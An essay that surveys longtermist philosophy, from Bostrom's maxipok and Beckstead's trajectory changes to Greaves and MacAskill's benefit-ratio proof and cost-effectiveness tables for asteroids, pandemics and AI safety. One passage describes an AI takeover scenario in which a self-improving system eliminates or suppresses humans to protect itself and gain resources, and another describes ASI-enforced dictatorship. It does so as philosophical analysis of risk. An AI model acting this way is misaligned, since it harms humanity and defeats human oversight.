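Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean any intelligent life that originated on Earth, and he counts a sufficiently powerful machine civilisation as technologically mature. So if machines killed us all and went on to flourish, that might not be an existential catastrophe on his definition. Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This raises the same question, because his definition is not solely about *Homo sapiens*, according to the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*. Greaves adds that even a takeover by unconscious AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI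 creates large numbers of other beings with good lives.

*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, a post on the EA Forum, uses this possibility to argue that AI doesn't threaten an astronomical catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. An asteroid would leave a lifeless or barely habitable world, but AI systems that destroyed humanity could build a civilisation and settle space themselves, which the post calls a "catastrophe of replacement". The argument works if the machines' civilisation would probably be about as good as ours. If there is a 60% chance that it would be worthless, as in the third row of the table, we should expect to lose more than half of the future's value. Greaves notes that where the evidence allows more than one reasonable set of probabilities, it may be indeterminate whether a takeover by unaligned AI would be an existential catastrophe.

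Greaves also describes a dictatorship that uses powerful AI to make itself permanent. Nobody outside its inner circle knows this, so the population keeps hoping to overthrow it. If we defined a catastrophe as any event that would be strong evidence of a terrible future, the population's discovery that the dictatorship is permanent would count as one. Greaves would rather say that the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over, so she prefers to ask how an event would change the world's prospects, not what we could infer from it.

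Anyone who follows maxipok has to define existential catastrophe before applying the rule to AI. If she counts only losses of at least 90% of the future's expected value, the rule gives her no reason to prevent the takeover in the third row, which would destroy 60%.

### Beckstead's dissertation

Beckstead avoided the need for a threshold by arguing for something broader than reducing existential risk. He wrote his dissertation at Rutgers University with comments from Bostrom on the early stages, and MacAskill read every chapter. By July 2013 he had become a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, according to the introduction to an interview by Muehlhauser (2013), in *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*. What seems to be an earlier plan of the dissertation, by Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, has a chapter called "The Case for Focusing on Existential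 Risk", which presents reducing that risk as the top global priority under certain assumptions. In the finished version, by Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, the priority is to do what is best for the general trajectory along which our descendants will develop. His argument has four premises:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
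2. If so, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some of the things we could do would have an expected effect on our descendants' trajectory that is not ridiculously small.
4. If the future is that valuable and we can affect it to that degree, what matters most is doing what is best for the trajectory.

The first premise is modest, because it requires only that we may survive for so long. The second needs four assumptions about value. Under Period Independence, each period of history contributes to the value of the whole independently of how the other periods go. Under Additionality, a period in which people live good lives is better than an empty one. Under Temporal Impartiality, it doesn't matter when a period occurs, and under Risk Neutrality, an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

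Together, the first three imply that ten million equally good centuries are worth ten million times as much as one. Risk Neutrality then implies that a 0.1% chance of all ten million is worth as much as 10,000 of them for certain.

A person can resist this result by rejecting any of the four assumptions. People with person-affecting views reject Additionality, those who discount future welfare reject Temporal Impartiality, and those who think good centuries add less and less value as history goes on reject Period Independence. Beckstead spends a chapter each on person-affecting views and diminishing value, and concludes that both face extreme difficulties.

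Beckstead is much less confident about Risk Neutrality. The simplest assumptions that support his thesis also imply fanaticism, which he defines as preferring any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, to any chance of a finitely good one. He found that rejecting fanaticism was inconsistent with other principles that seemed very obvious. He admitted he had no solution, and recommended that we go on using our inconsistent principles but "use them tastefully". This leaves open at what point a chance becomes too small to act on.

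The four assumptions are weaker than the total utilitarian axiology. They don't say how to value what happens within a century, so someone who cares about equality or average welfare in each century could accept them. Greaves and MacAskill credit Beckstead with arguing from a "somewhat broader set of assumptions" than Bostrom. But the assumptions still imply a version of the Repugnant Conclusion across time, since enough centuries of barely worthwhile lives would be better than one magnificent century.

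Beckstead's third premise is empirical, and he says that settling it would take a lot of information about the world. The fourth is mostly multiplication, since even a small fraction of an astronomical value is very large. He sets aside moral considerations other than good and bad consequences for the world, so his conclusion is an axiological claim and not yet a claim about duty.

### The proposed adjustment

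Beckstead's *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (May 2013) used the same idea to criticise Bostrom directly. Beckstead distinguished three kinds of benefit an act can have. If we cure a child's blindness, the benefit to the child is a proximate benefit. The child's country might also develop slightly faster as a result, which Beckstead calls speeding up development. The third kind, a trajectory change, alters the course of history itself. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so Edison mostly sped things up. But Christianity and the US Constitution could easily have turned out differently, and Beckstead thinks both have changed the world's trajectory. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme trajectory change, and saving a dolphin species would be a much smaller one.

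Beckstead accepted that Bostrom had plausible arguments for ranking existential risk reduction above proximate benefits and faster development. But Bostrom also needed to show that reducing existential risk was better than every other kind of trajectory change, and Beckstead could find no robust argument for that. He therefore proposed replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory" in the last steps of Bostrom's argument. The new conclusion is more plausible because it also covers other lasting changes, but it gives less guidance.

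Small improvements can be very valuable if they last. Beckstead's example is a change in social norms that makes the future one millionth better. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives, that is worth ten billion lives, more than the present population. It is worth as much as reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million, if humanity would otherwise be sure to survive and enjoy those 10¹⁶ lives. Preventing extinction altogether would be far better, but to decide where to put our next pound or hour of work, we would also need to know how tractable each problem is and how many people are already working on it.

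The difficulty is showing that small improvements would last. Beckstead concedes that future people could usually solve their own problems, so solving one for them in advance achieves little. He mentions two exceptions. If our values change for the worse, our descendants may not see that anything is wrong. And a bad standard can become too expensive to change, as with the QWERTY keyboard, though he is interested in effects that last much longer.

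He thinks this favours broad strategies, such as improving education, science and politics, or spreading humanitarian values. Researchers can try to list the largest existential risks and look for ways to reduce each one, but smaller trajectory changes are too numerous and unpredictable to plan for individually. He points out that nobody could have predicted the lasting effects of Jesus's life.

This reason is weaker than it looks, because Beckstead's thesis is about expected effects. If nobody could have predicted how a religion would change the world, its founding had no clear expected effect on the far future, good or bad. Better schools will matter by this standard only if they tend to improve the world for a very long time, which Beckstead believes but doesn't show. He admits that estimating such effects is extremely hard. He also says that we often have very little sense of whether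 research on AI risk is making progress. He concludes only that people who want to shape the far future should take broad strategies more seriously.

AI fits Beckstead's framework at least as well as it fits Bostrom's. In a forum comment about one of his talks, he recommended thinking of AI as a source of long-term technological and cultural lock-in rather than as a global catastrophic risk. On this view, the importance of a takeover depends on how good the resulting civilisation would be, so we don't have to decide whether it crosses some threshold. A takeover that reduced the future's value by 30% would count for less than one that reduced it by 90%, but it would still count.

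### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead sent Bostrom the argument before posting it and published Bostrom's reply underneath. Bostrom pointed out that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until we arrive at "do what is best". A philosopher who stopped there would have achieved "perfect sterility". To get useful advice, he said, we have to look at the world as well as our concepts.

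He also thought Beckstead had drawn the contrast too sharply. Becoming permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state already counts as an existential catastrophe, so many trajectory changes fall under maxipok. The rule also favors neither targeted nor broad methods, so someone following it could decide that improving education is the best way to reduce existential risk.

Bostrom's main defence was that existential risk is a more useful concept if likely futures fall into two groups, very good ones and very bad ones. Suppose that half of all possible futures are worth 98 out of 100 and the other half are worth 2. Making every good future perfect would add 0.5 × 2 = 1 to the expected value. Raising the chance of a good future by one percentage point would add 0.96, almost as much. If futures are divided like this, we lose very little by ignoring the differences between good ones.

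Suppose instead that the values of possible futures are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and that only those below 10 count as catastrophes. Moving one percentage point of probability from the catastrophes to the OK outcomes, at their average values of 5 and 55, would add 0.5 to the expected value. Making every future between 10 and 90 better by two points would add 1.6, but would count for nothing under maxipok. Bostrom accepted that in a world like this existential risk would be a less useful concept and we would need "a more complicated calculation".

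He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. The first is that humanity either goes extinct or it doesn't. The second, which he offered only as "a thought", is that many sufficiently good civilisations might approach the best possible course over time. He also granted that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and affect the long-term outcome accordingly.

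Beckstead agreed that this was a key question. He replied that the astronomical waste argument can't by itself show that existential risk matters more than other lasting changes unless we can be highly confident that surviving civilisations end up close to the best possible outcome. Bostrom's reply gives little ground for such confidence, and *Beyond Existential Risk* later took up the same question to argue against maxipok.

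## Greaves and MacAskill's strong longtermism: the thesis and its proof

Beckstead and Bostrom disagreed about which goal to recommend to people who want to shape the far future. Greaves and MacAskill instead ask how much of the value of our options lies in the far future. They use "longtermism" for the weaker view that we should be particularly concerned with making the far future go well, and they defend strong longtermism. The strong thesis does not mention extinction or existential risk, which appear in the argument only as examples of how we might affect the far future.

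### The two clauses

In the 2021 working paper, axiological strong longtermism (ASL) covers "the most important decision situations facing agents today". It makes two claims about them:

- Clause (i): "Every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future."
- Clause (ii): any such option "delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future".

If clause (i) holds, a shortlist drawn up by looking only at far-future effects will include the best options. Clause (ii) adds that the best options do most of their good in the far future. Neither clause implies the other. Suppose that every project helps the far future as much as it helps people today. The best project overall is then also the best for the far future, so clause (i) holds, but it does no more good later than it does now, so clause (ii) fails.

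The far future means everything after some surprisingly distant date, say 100 years from the decision. Moving the date hardly changes the share of future people who live after it. Greaves and Tarsney take 10¹⁶ as a typical low estimate of the number of future lives and place about 10⁸ of them in the next century. The second number looks too low, since there are more than 100 million births a year. But even with ten billion births, the next century would contain only a millionth of the total, and the next thousand years a hundred-thousandth. The date matters more for prediction, because fewer foreseeable effects fall after a later date, which makes the thesis harder to satisfy.

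A benefit is an increase in value over a status quo in which the money or time goes to waste. Greaves and MacAskill assess benefits ex ante, using the information available when we choose, so a sensible project that fails through bad luck still counts as a good option. An option is near-best if its benefit is a large enough proportion of the largest available, for instance 90%. "Much larger" means larger by some multiple. Both claims are comparative, so ASL allows near-future benefits to be very large, as when a charity saves a child from malaria.

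Because the status quo is wasting the money, a foundation that stops buying malaria nets to fund pandemic research forgoes a benefit to the present but does not harm it in this sense. Greaves and MacAskill doubt that a different status quo would affect their argument much, but it would affect one step of the proof.

### The benefit ratio

Greaves and MacAskill derive ASL from a condition they call the benefit ratio (BR). BR holds if the greatest far-future benefit we can achieve without net harm to the near future is many times the greatest near-future benefit we can achieve. Suppose a foundation has four options, with these expected benefits:

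| Option | Near future | Far future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria nets | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pandemic research | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Pandemic research that also improves today's clinics | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Pandemic research staffed by closing hospitals | −60 | 145 | 85 |

The greatest near-future benefit is 10, and the greatest far-future benefit without net near-future harm is 100, so BR holds with a multiple of 10.

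For the general proof, let *N*(*x*) and *F*(*x*) be the near-future and far-future benefits of an option *x*, and let *V*(*x*) be their sum. Let *N*\* and *V*\* be the greatest near-future and overall benefits available, and let *F′* be the greatest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm. BR with a multiple of *k* means that *F′* ≥ *kN*\*. If a near-best option may fall short of the best by a share *e*, then *x* is near-best when *V*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *e*)*V*\*. The proof of clause (ii) has four steps:

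1. The option that yields *F′* does no net harm in the near future, so its total benefit is at least *F′*. Hence *V*\* ≥ *F′*.
2. A near-best option therefore has *V*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *e*)*F′*.
3. No option has a near-future benefit above *N*\*, so *F*(*x*) = *V*(*x*) − *N*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *e*)*F′* − *N*\*.
4. Since *F′* ≥ *kN*\*, it follows that *F*(*x*) ≥ [*k*(1 − *e*) − 1]*N*\*. And since *N*\* ≥ *N*(*x*), the far-future benefit of *x* is at least *k*(1 − *e*) − 1 times its near-future benefit.

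With *k* = 10 and *e* = 0.1, the guaranteed multiple is 10 × 0.9 − 1 = 8. The research that also improves clinics only just qualifies as near-best, with a total of 90, and its far-future benefit is exactly 8 times its near-future benefit, so the guaranteed multiple cannot be higher. With *k* = 2, it is only 0.8 and clause (ii) could fail, which is why BR requires the far-future benefit to be *many* times greater.

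Clause (i) has a similar proof. BR implies that *N*\* is at most *F′*/*k*, so step 3 gives *F*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *e* − 1/*k*)*F′*. In the example, *F*(*x*) is at least 80% of *F′* for every option *x* with at least 90% of the greatest overall benefit.

The proof is simple arithmetic, so almost everything depends on whether BR is true. Establishing BR requires an upper estimate of what money can achieve in the near future and a single far-future project that does many times better. Greaves and MacAskill take malaria nets as their benchmark and argue that work on asteroids, pandemics and AI beats it. They leave out the nets' long-run effects, and they allow that distributing nets might be the best way of helping the far future, though they think this unlikely. So accepting ASL doesn't by itself commit anyone to a particular cause.

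### Options that harm the present

The proof of clause (i) compares near-best options with *F′*, the greatest far-future benefit available without net near-future harm, but clause (i) is about the greatest far-future benefit available by any means. In the table, this is 145, from closing the hospitals. Plain pandemic research is the best option overall, but its far-future benefit is 69% of 145, so clause (i) is false if near-best for the far future means at least 80% of the maximum. Greaves and MacAskill therefore prove it only after removing options that do net harm in the near future. Without the hospital closures, the greatest far-future benefit is 100 and clause (i) holds.

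They call this restriction innocuous for their argument. It matters only if the harm is large compared with the far-future benefits at stake, as it is in the table. If closing the hospitals did a harm of only 5, the total would be 140, closing them would be the best option overall, and clause (i) would hold without the restriction. The restriction sets aside cases where harming people today is the best option, but it doesn't show that there are none. Whether we may harm people in such cases is a question for a theory of duty.

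If the status quo were buying malaria nets, plain pandemic research would count as a net harm of 10, because people would lose nets they would otherwise have had. The restriction would then remove the kind of option that Greaves and MacAskill want to recommend.

### The washing-out objection

BR would be false if the expected differences between our options shrank over time, fast enough that near-future effects made up most of the total. Greaves and MacAskill call this the washing-out hypothesis. If a policy's expected benefit shrinks by 1% a year, only 37% of the total comes after the first century. For the far-future benefit to be ten times the near-future benefit, the yearly benefit would have to shrink by less than about 0.1% a year.

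The washing-out hypothesis is about expected effects, not actual ones. Even a trip to the shops may change when someone conceives a child, and so who is alive centuries later. But we have no idea whether such changes will be good or bad, so they plausibly cancel out in expectation. Greaves and MacAskill accept that effects wash out in some decisions, but they deny this happens when a society decides how to spend its resources, because some of its options might affect which persistent state the world enters.

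Greaves and MacAskill consider every condition the world could be in at a single moment, and picture history as a path through these conditions. A persistent state is a set of these conditions that we should expect the world to stay in for an extremely long time once it enters. Suppose there are two such states, one much better than the other. The world is in neither, but might soon settle into one of them, and we can now change the probability that it settles into the better one. The effect will last as long as the state does.

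For example, suppose the better state is worth 10 units a year more than the worse one, and whichever state the world enters will last a million years. Raising the probability of the better state by one in 100,000 is then worth 100 units in expectation. If the states lasted only a thousand years, it would be worth 0.1 units.

Because the definition uses expected duration, a state can count as persistent even if it will probably end soon. A small chance of lasting a billion years can make its expected duration very long, just as such a chance accounted for all of the 100 trillion expected future people.

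### Extinction and AI as persistent states

Extinction fits the definition of a persistent state best, since humanity is extremely unlikely to evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill say that humanity's existence is a persistent state too, because its expected duration is vast. But humanity already exists, which doesn't quite fit their description of a world that has not yet entered any of these states. This doesn't matter if survival really is persistent, because leaving a good state that would have lasted is as great a loss as failing to enter it. However, survival is not very persistent if the risk of extinction stays high in later centuries. Bostrom's 2003 argument faced the same difficulty.

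Their other main example is artificial superintelligence (ASI). They describe two ways it might lead to lock-in, where values, institutions or power enter a persistent state. In a takeover, an AI system improves itself until it is superintelligent, then eliminates or permanently suppresses humans to protect itself and gain resources. In what they call entrenchment, an authoritarian country develops ASI first and uses it to dominate the world. AI police and soldiers prevent rebellions and coups, and before the ruler dies, he hands control to an ASI that shares his goals.

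They expect such a regime could last as long as civilisation does, because an ASI could monitor all of society, copy itself and never age. These abilities would remove several of the ways dictatorships have ended, but they wouldn't obviously prevent conflict between rival AI systems or gradual changes in the ruling system's goals. So how software works makes it plausible that an AI regime would persist, whereas extinction is almost certainly permanent. On the other hand, the AI example doesn't depend on the view that creating more people is good, because the population may be large whoever is in control.

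Greaves and MacAskill also point to two indirect options. The first is research. Even if no project we know of beats malaria nets on present evidence, research could be worth far more than nets if it would very probably find one that does, and if later governments or philanthropists acted on the results. The second is to invest money in a fund that pays out when a good opportunity arises. They conclude that BR fails only if nothing we could do now has more than a negligible effect on the far future's expected value, and it is nearly certain that no opportunity to have a larger effect will arise or come to light later.

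The fund depends on its managers keeping to its purpose. Greaves and MacAskill argue that even a 90% chance of misuse over a century amounts to only about 2% a year, which investment returns should outweigh. They think 2% is pessimistic, because at that rate Texas's Permanent School Fund, which dates from 1854, would have had only a one in thirty chance of surviving this long. But a fund can survive without keeping to its original purpose, and it is easier to check whether money has gone to schools than whether it will help people a million years from now.

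### Which assumptions matter

Greaves and MacAskill treat three of their assumptions as inessential to their argument: that the ex ante value of an option is its expected value, that value is the sum of welfare, and that the values of the near and far future can be added together. They adopt these to make the calculations possible, then argue that their conclusion still holds under plausible changes to them.

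The assumption that near-future and far-future value can be added is harder to drop than this suggests, because the proof treats *V*(*x*) as the sum of *N*(*x*) and *F*(*x*). Someone who thinks equality between generations matters, for instance, may deny that we can value the far future separately from what happens now. She could still agree that preventing an AI dictatorship is the best use of money, but she would need a different definition of far-future benefit to state ASL and a different proof to establish it.

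Greaves and MacAskill call a zero discount rate on future welfare "near-essential". In the 2019 version of their paper, they give an example with a constant population, constant welfare and a discount rate of 1% a year. They put all welfare after the first century at about a third of the welfare within it. The correct proportion is 58%; a third is roughly the later welfare's share of the whole. With either figure, most of the value would lie in the first century.

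Greaves and MacAskill describe a zero rate as almost universally accepted among moral philosophers and "reasonably widespread" among economists. But only 38% of the specialist economists in the survey they cite accepted a rate of zero or close to it. According to the 2019 version, the median among the experts who preferred a higher rate was 1%, which is enough to defeat the argument. A reader who trusts these economists over the philosophers therefore has a reason to reject ASL that doesn't depend on any claim about asteroids or AI.

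Greaves and MacAskill say their argument may also need the assumption that we should weigh very small probabilities in the same way as larger ones. Most of the projects they discuss will probably make no difference, and have high expected value only because they might make an enormous one. They regard this assumption as one of the most plausible places for their argument to fail.

### How the thesis changed between versions

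The thesis became narrower in one respect and more demanding in others between 2019 and 2021.

| | 2019 version | 2021 version |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | "a wide class of decision situations" | "the most important decision situations facing agents today" |
| Condition on options | The best option overall is in a fairly small set of options that are best for the far future | Every near-best option overall is near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future |
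| Start of the far future | 100 or even 1,000 years away | Say, 100 years away |
| Main argument | Average effects over a very long future | The benefit ratio |
| Name for lasting conditions | Attractor states | Persistent states |
| Expected future people | At least 10¹⁵ | At least 10²⁴, with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴ as lower estimates |

The 2019 definition had a technical weakness, because whether a set of options is "fairly small" depends on how we count the options. If a foundation has a thousand options, the best one overall might be among the fifty best for the far future and yet do much less for it than the top one. The 2021 definition measures the size of the benefits instead.

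The 2019 argument compared averages. If there is a 1% chance that humanity lasts a billion years, its expected future is ten million years, or 100,000 centuries. An action that improves this whole period does more good than one that helps only the next century if its average effect per year is more than 1/100,000 as large. Greaves and MacAskill called this "a very low bar", but admitted that the argument was not a proof, because it didn't show that anyone could affect the far future at all. By replacing averages with BR, they made our ability to affect the far future the main thing to establish.

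They also became less confident that the thesis applies widely. In 2019 they thought that if ASL held for a philanthropist free to support any cause, it probably held for a fairly wide variety of other decisions. In 2021 they said it was "possible, but far from obvious" that far-future effects matter most in a much wider class of decisions, such as whether to have a child. Greaves and colleagues describe its scope as "in many situations".

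The 2025 book chapter seems to keep the narrower approach. Greaves and Tarsney quoted it before publication, and they give the same brief statement as the 2021 paper, that "impact on the far future is the most important feature of our actions today".

### Which decisions are the most important?

In the 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill identify the most important decisions as how a society or an individual should spend money that could go to any cause, and which career an individual should choose. To show that ASL applies to individuals, they imagine Shivani, a philanthropist who has $10,000 in the 2019 version. Her money will do much less good than a government's budget, whether she spends it on malaria nets or on AI safety. If both benefits shrink in proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. BR could fail for her if small donations to far-future causes did disproportionately little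 good, but Greaves and MacAskill think diminishing returns are more likely, because sensible funders take the best opportunities first.

They say that these decisions are among the most important precisely because we can use them to influence the far future. This implies that they matter more than any decisions whose effects lie mainly in the present, so the claim is substantial, even though it may look circular, as if they had selected the decisions in which the far future matters most and then concluded that it matters most in them. Because ASL is limited to these decisions, it tells us little about most decisions, including those of a teacher planning a lesson or a health minister choosing between two hospitals.

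### Thorstad on the scope of longtermism

Others have applied longtermism more widely. Thorstad (2021), in *The scope of longtermism*, notes that Beckstead and Mogensen extend it to decisions about global health, and that Owen Cotton-Barratt has suggested that even what we choose to talk about at dinner should promote far-future goals. Thorstad argues that the thesis may be true of far fewer decisions.

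He concentrates on swamping options, whose expected long-term benefits are larger than the short-term effects of any alternative. An option can be best for the far future without swamping anything, if what is best for people today is also best for their descendants. But then longtermism would hardly change what we do, and it would give us a weaker reason to set aside other duties.

Thorstad accepts that there may be real cases of swamping, such as the Spaceguard Survey, a programme funded by the US Congress to find dangerous asteroids. Using deliberately cautious assumptions, he puts its cost at about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars to save a life today. But his assumptions imply a cost of about $42,000. They are 10¹³ future lives, one large asteroid impact every 6,000 centuries, and a one in a million chance that an undetected impact would cause extinction,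 which together give about 1,700 expected lives for $70 million. The $7 figure seems to leave out the chance of an impact. On these assumptions the survey does worse than malaria nets, though with 10¹⁵ future lives it would cost about $420 per life and do better. So even the case Thorstad concedes depends on a fairly large estimate of the future population.

He then describes three features of ordinary decisions that make swamping less likely. One is that the probability of a large long-term effect often falls faster than the size of the effect grows. For example, if a decision's long-term effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten lives, the chance of saving more than fifty lives is less than one in a million, so astronomical benefits add almost nothing to the decision's expected value.

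As evidence, Thorstad cites research on how long the effects of historical events last. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. Half a century after the American bombing of Japan and Vietnam, researchers found no significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least bombed areas. Other research suggests longer effects, such as the African slave trade reducing trust in the regions it hit hardest, but Thorstad thinks these findings are few and often disputed. This is good evidence that most events don't permanently change a country's prosperity. It is much weaker evidence about extinction or a permanent dictatorship, because humanity could not recover from either as Japan recovered from the bombing.

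A second feature is that possible good and bad effects cancel out. Thorstad argues that if our evidence about an act's long-term effects is weak, we should think benefits and harms about equally likely. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western civilisation, but it is still very hard to say whether the change was for the better. He also calls this washing out, though here the expected effect is small because we can't tell its direction, not because it fades. In response to a similar worry, Greaves and MacAskill say that AI safety research has an intended effect, and that it would be too pessimistic to think it no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This reply helps with projects aimed at a particular danger, but not with everyday acts such as dinner conversation.

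Thorstad's remaining feature is that people are often unaware of the options that would do the most for the far future. Greaves and MacAskill need only one sufficiently good option that we do know of, so this need not undermine their argument for a philanthropist who knows about pandemic research. It is a bigger problem for the claim that longtermism applies to most decisions, because most people choose from a short list of familiar options.

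### Minimal and expansive longtermism

Greaves and Tarsney reach a similar view from within longtermism. They take for granted the usual argument for reducing existential risks from advanced technology, such as AI and biotechnology, but think it supports only what they call minimal longtermism. Many longtermists appear to believe an expansive version.

| | Minimal longtermism | Expansive longtermism |
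|---|---|---|
| Ways to improve the far future | Perhaps only work aimed directly at technological existential risks | Very many, of which reducing these risks is just a clear example |
| Decisions in which the far future matters most | Perhaps only those of philanthropists, people choosing careers and some policymakers | Nearly all decisions by nearly everyone |
| Resources to redirect before the thesis stops being true | Perhaps less than 2% of world GDP | Possibly more than 50% of world GDP |

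Someone might hold the expansive view on one of these points and the minimal view on another. Greaves and Tarsney think expansive longtermism may be true, but the arguments for it are weaker and more speculative than those for minimal longtermism.

Greaves and MacAskill point out that extinction has a clear lock-in mechanism, while most other plans for the far future rely on long, uncertain causal chains. They find the argument that faster economic growth would help by shortening the period in which technology is dangerous inconclusive. Growth might also bring advanced AI sooner, when the governments and companies building it have worse values than they would have had later. They are more confident that better education and forecasting would reduce existential risk, but are unsure by how much.

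They add that if reducing technological risks is the only thing that works, it would be more informative to say that these risks matter most, and the word "longtermism" might lead people to fund hopeless projects alongside valuable ones. Beckstead's proposal to aim at trajectory changes in general is likewise useful only if we know how to bring about other lasting changes.

The amount already being spent matters because BR is a claim about the next pound or dollar. Suppose the best far-future project is now 1,000 times better than malaria nets, and that this multiple falls in inverse proportion to spending on such projects. After a hundredfold increase in spending, the multiple would be 10, and after a thousandfold increase, there would be no advantage left. Greaves and MacAskill say in a note that the neglect of these problems is crucial to their argument, and that they aren't sure whether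 strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent 10% of its GDP on the best far-future projects.

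## The cost-effectiveness figures for asteroids, pandemics and AI

Strong longtermism follows from the benefit ratio if at least one project does many times as much good for the far future as the best charities do for people today. In their 2021 paper, Greaves and MacAskill look for such a project in asteroid detection, pandemic preparedness and AI safety. They estimate how much spending $100 would reduce the probability of human extinction, or of something equally bad, and multiply that by the number of future lives at stake.

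### Three estimates of the future population

To estimate the number of lives, they start from six scenarios by Toby Newberry. Each combines a duration for civilisation with the number of people it could support. Three allow for digital people, meaning conscious computer programs.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Total future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth only, for as long as a typical mammal species | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
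| Earth only, with digital people | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital people | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital people | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

Even a small chance of one of the larger futures accounts for most of the expected lives. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, whatever probabilities we give the other futures. Greaves and MacAskill conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴, and they use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. A 0.1% chance of settling the Solar System without digital people would be enough to reach that figure.

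Many readers will not want the argument to depend on small chances of space settlement, so "The Case for Strong Longtermism" adds two lower figures. The low estimate of 10¹⁸ assumes a one in a billion chance of settling the Solar System and no chance of digital people or of settling anywhere further. The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ takes the first row of the table and assumes no chance of anything larger.

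The restricted estimate is cautious about technology, but it still assumes that ten billion people will live in every century for a million years. A more pessimistic estimate can be based on the 200,000 years our species has survived natural dangers. From this record, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated that humanity can expect at least another 87,000 years before a natural cause wipes it out. At ten billion lives a century, that is about 9 × 10¹² lives, an eleventh of the restricted estimate. Thorstad and others doubt that we should multiply by so many lives, because human-made dangers may cut the future short.

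### The price of saving a life today

GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. Greaves and MacAskill treat this as a rough upper limit on what money can do in the near future. They admit that a more speculative project might do better, but the foundation Open Philanthropy had tried hard to find better ways of helping people in the short run and had struggled. They also set aside campaigns against factory farming, which would require comparing animal suffering with human lives.

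The figures assume that bed nets would go on saving lives at the same price even if society spent enormous sums on them. This assumption favors nets, because in practice the cheapest opportunities would run out.

### Asteroids and pandemics

NASA began the Spaceguard Survey in 1996, and by 2012 it had spent $71 million and tracked every asteroid more than 10 km across in over 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill assume that an impact of that size would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that, with warning, we could reduce this chance by a twentieth, by deflecting the asteroid or preparing bunkers and food. They conclude that each $100 spent reduced the probability of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. These figures imply that the chance of such an impact was about one in 1.4 million.

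After the survey, the chance that an undiscovered asteroid of this size will hit us in the next century is about one in 150 million, and finding the remaining ones would cost up to $1.2 billion. Multiplying that chance by the same 1% and 5% gives a reduction in extinction risk of one in 300 billion, the figure Thornley reports. Each $100 would then reduce the risk about 1,800 times less than it did in the original survey.

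For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use a paper by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who estimated the chance of an extinction-level pandemic in the next hundred years by three methods. The results ranged from one in 600,000 to one in 50. Greaves and MacAskill leave out the highest result, because Millett and Snyder-Beattie themselves consider its method flawed. They take the geometric mean of the other two results (the square root of their product) and get one in 22,000. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also estimated that spending $250 billion on healthcare systems would reduce the risk by at least 1% of its value. That is a reduction of about one in 2.2 million, or 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per $100.

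The result depends heavily on the choice of average. If one of the two remaining results was one in 600,000, the other must have been about one in 800, and their ordinary average is about one in 1,600. Using that average would raise the lives saved per $100 on the restricted estimate from 0.02 to 0.25, ten times the figure for nets. Greaves and MacAskill prefer the geometric mean because the ordinary average mostly reflects the higher of two very different numbers. That choice is cautious, and so is their use of the extreme upper end of the expected costs. Their cautious calculation therefore can't show that pandemic preparedness is better than nets on the restricted estimate, but it doesn't show that preparedness is worse.

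### AI compared with the others

For AI, "The Case for Strong Longtermism" assumes at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe as bad as extinction over the coming century, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. That spending would therefore lower the probability of catastrophe by at least one in 100,000, or 10⁻¹² per $100. The table compares the four projects, and its last column shows how many future lives there would have to be for each to save as many lives as the nets.

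| Use of $100 | Reduction in risk | Lives saved if 10²⁴ are at stake | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ | Future lives needed to match nets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey, up to 2012 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10¹³ |
| Further asteroid detection | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10¹⁶ |
| Pandemic preparedness | 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ |
| AI safety and policy | 10⁻¹² | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
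| Malaria nets (near future only) | – | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 | – |

On the main estimate, every project beats the nets by a factor of at least ten million. On the low estimate, further asteroid detection beats them by a factor of only about eleven. On the restricted estimate, AI is the only option still open that beats them, by a factor of 4,000. Greaves and MacAskill say that the benefit ratio holds "even on our restricted estimate", but that claim depends entirely on AI unless we count the indirect options of research and investment.

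With Bostrom's lower 2013 estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, pandemic preparedness saves about 1.8 lives per $100, about 70 times as many as bed nets. Further asteroid detection still saves fewer lives per $100 than bed nets.

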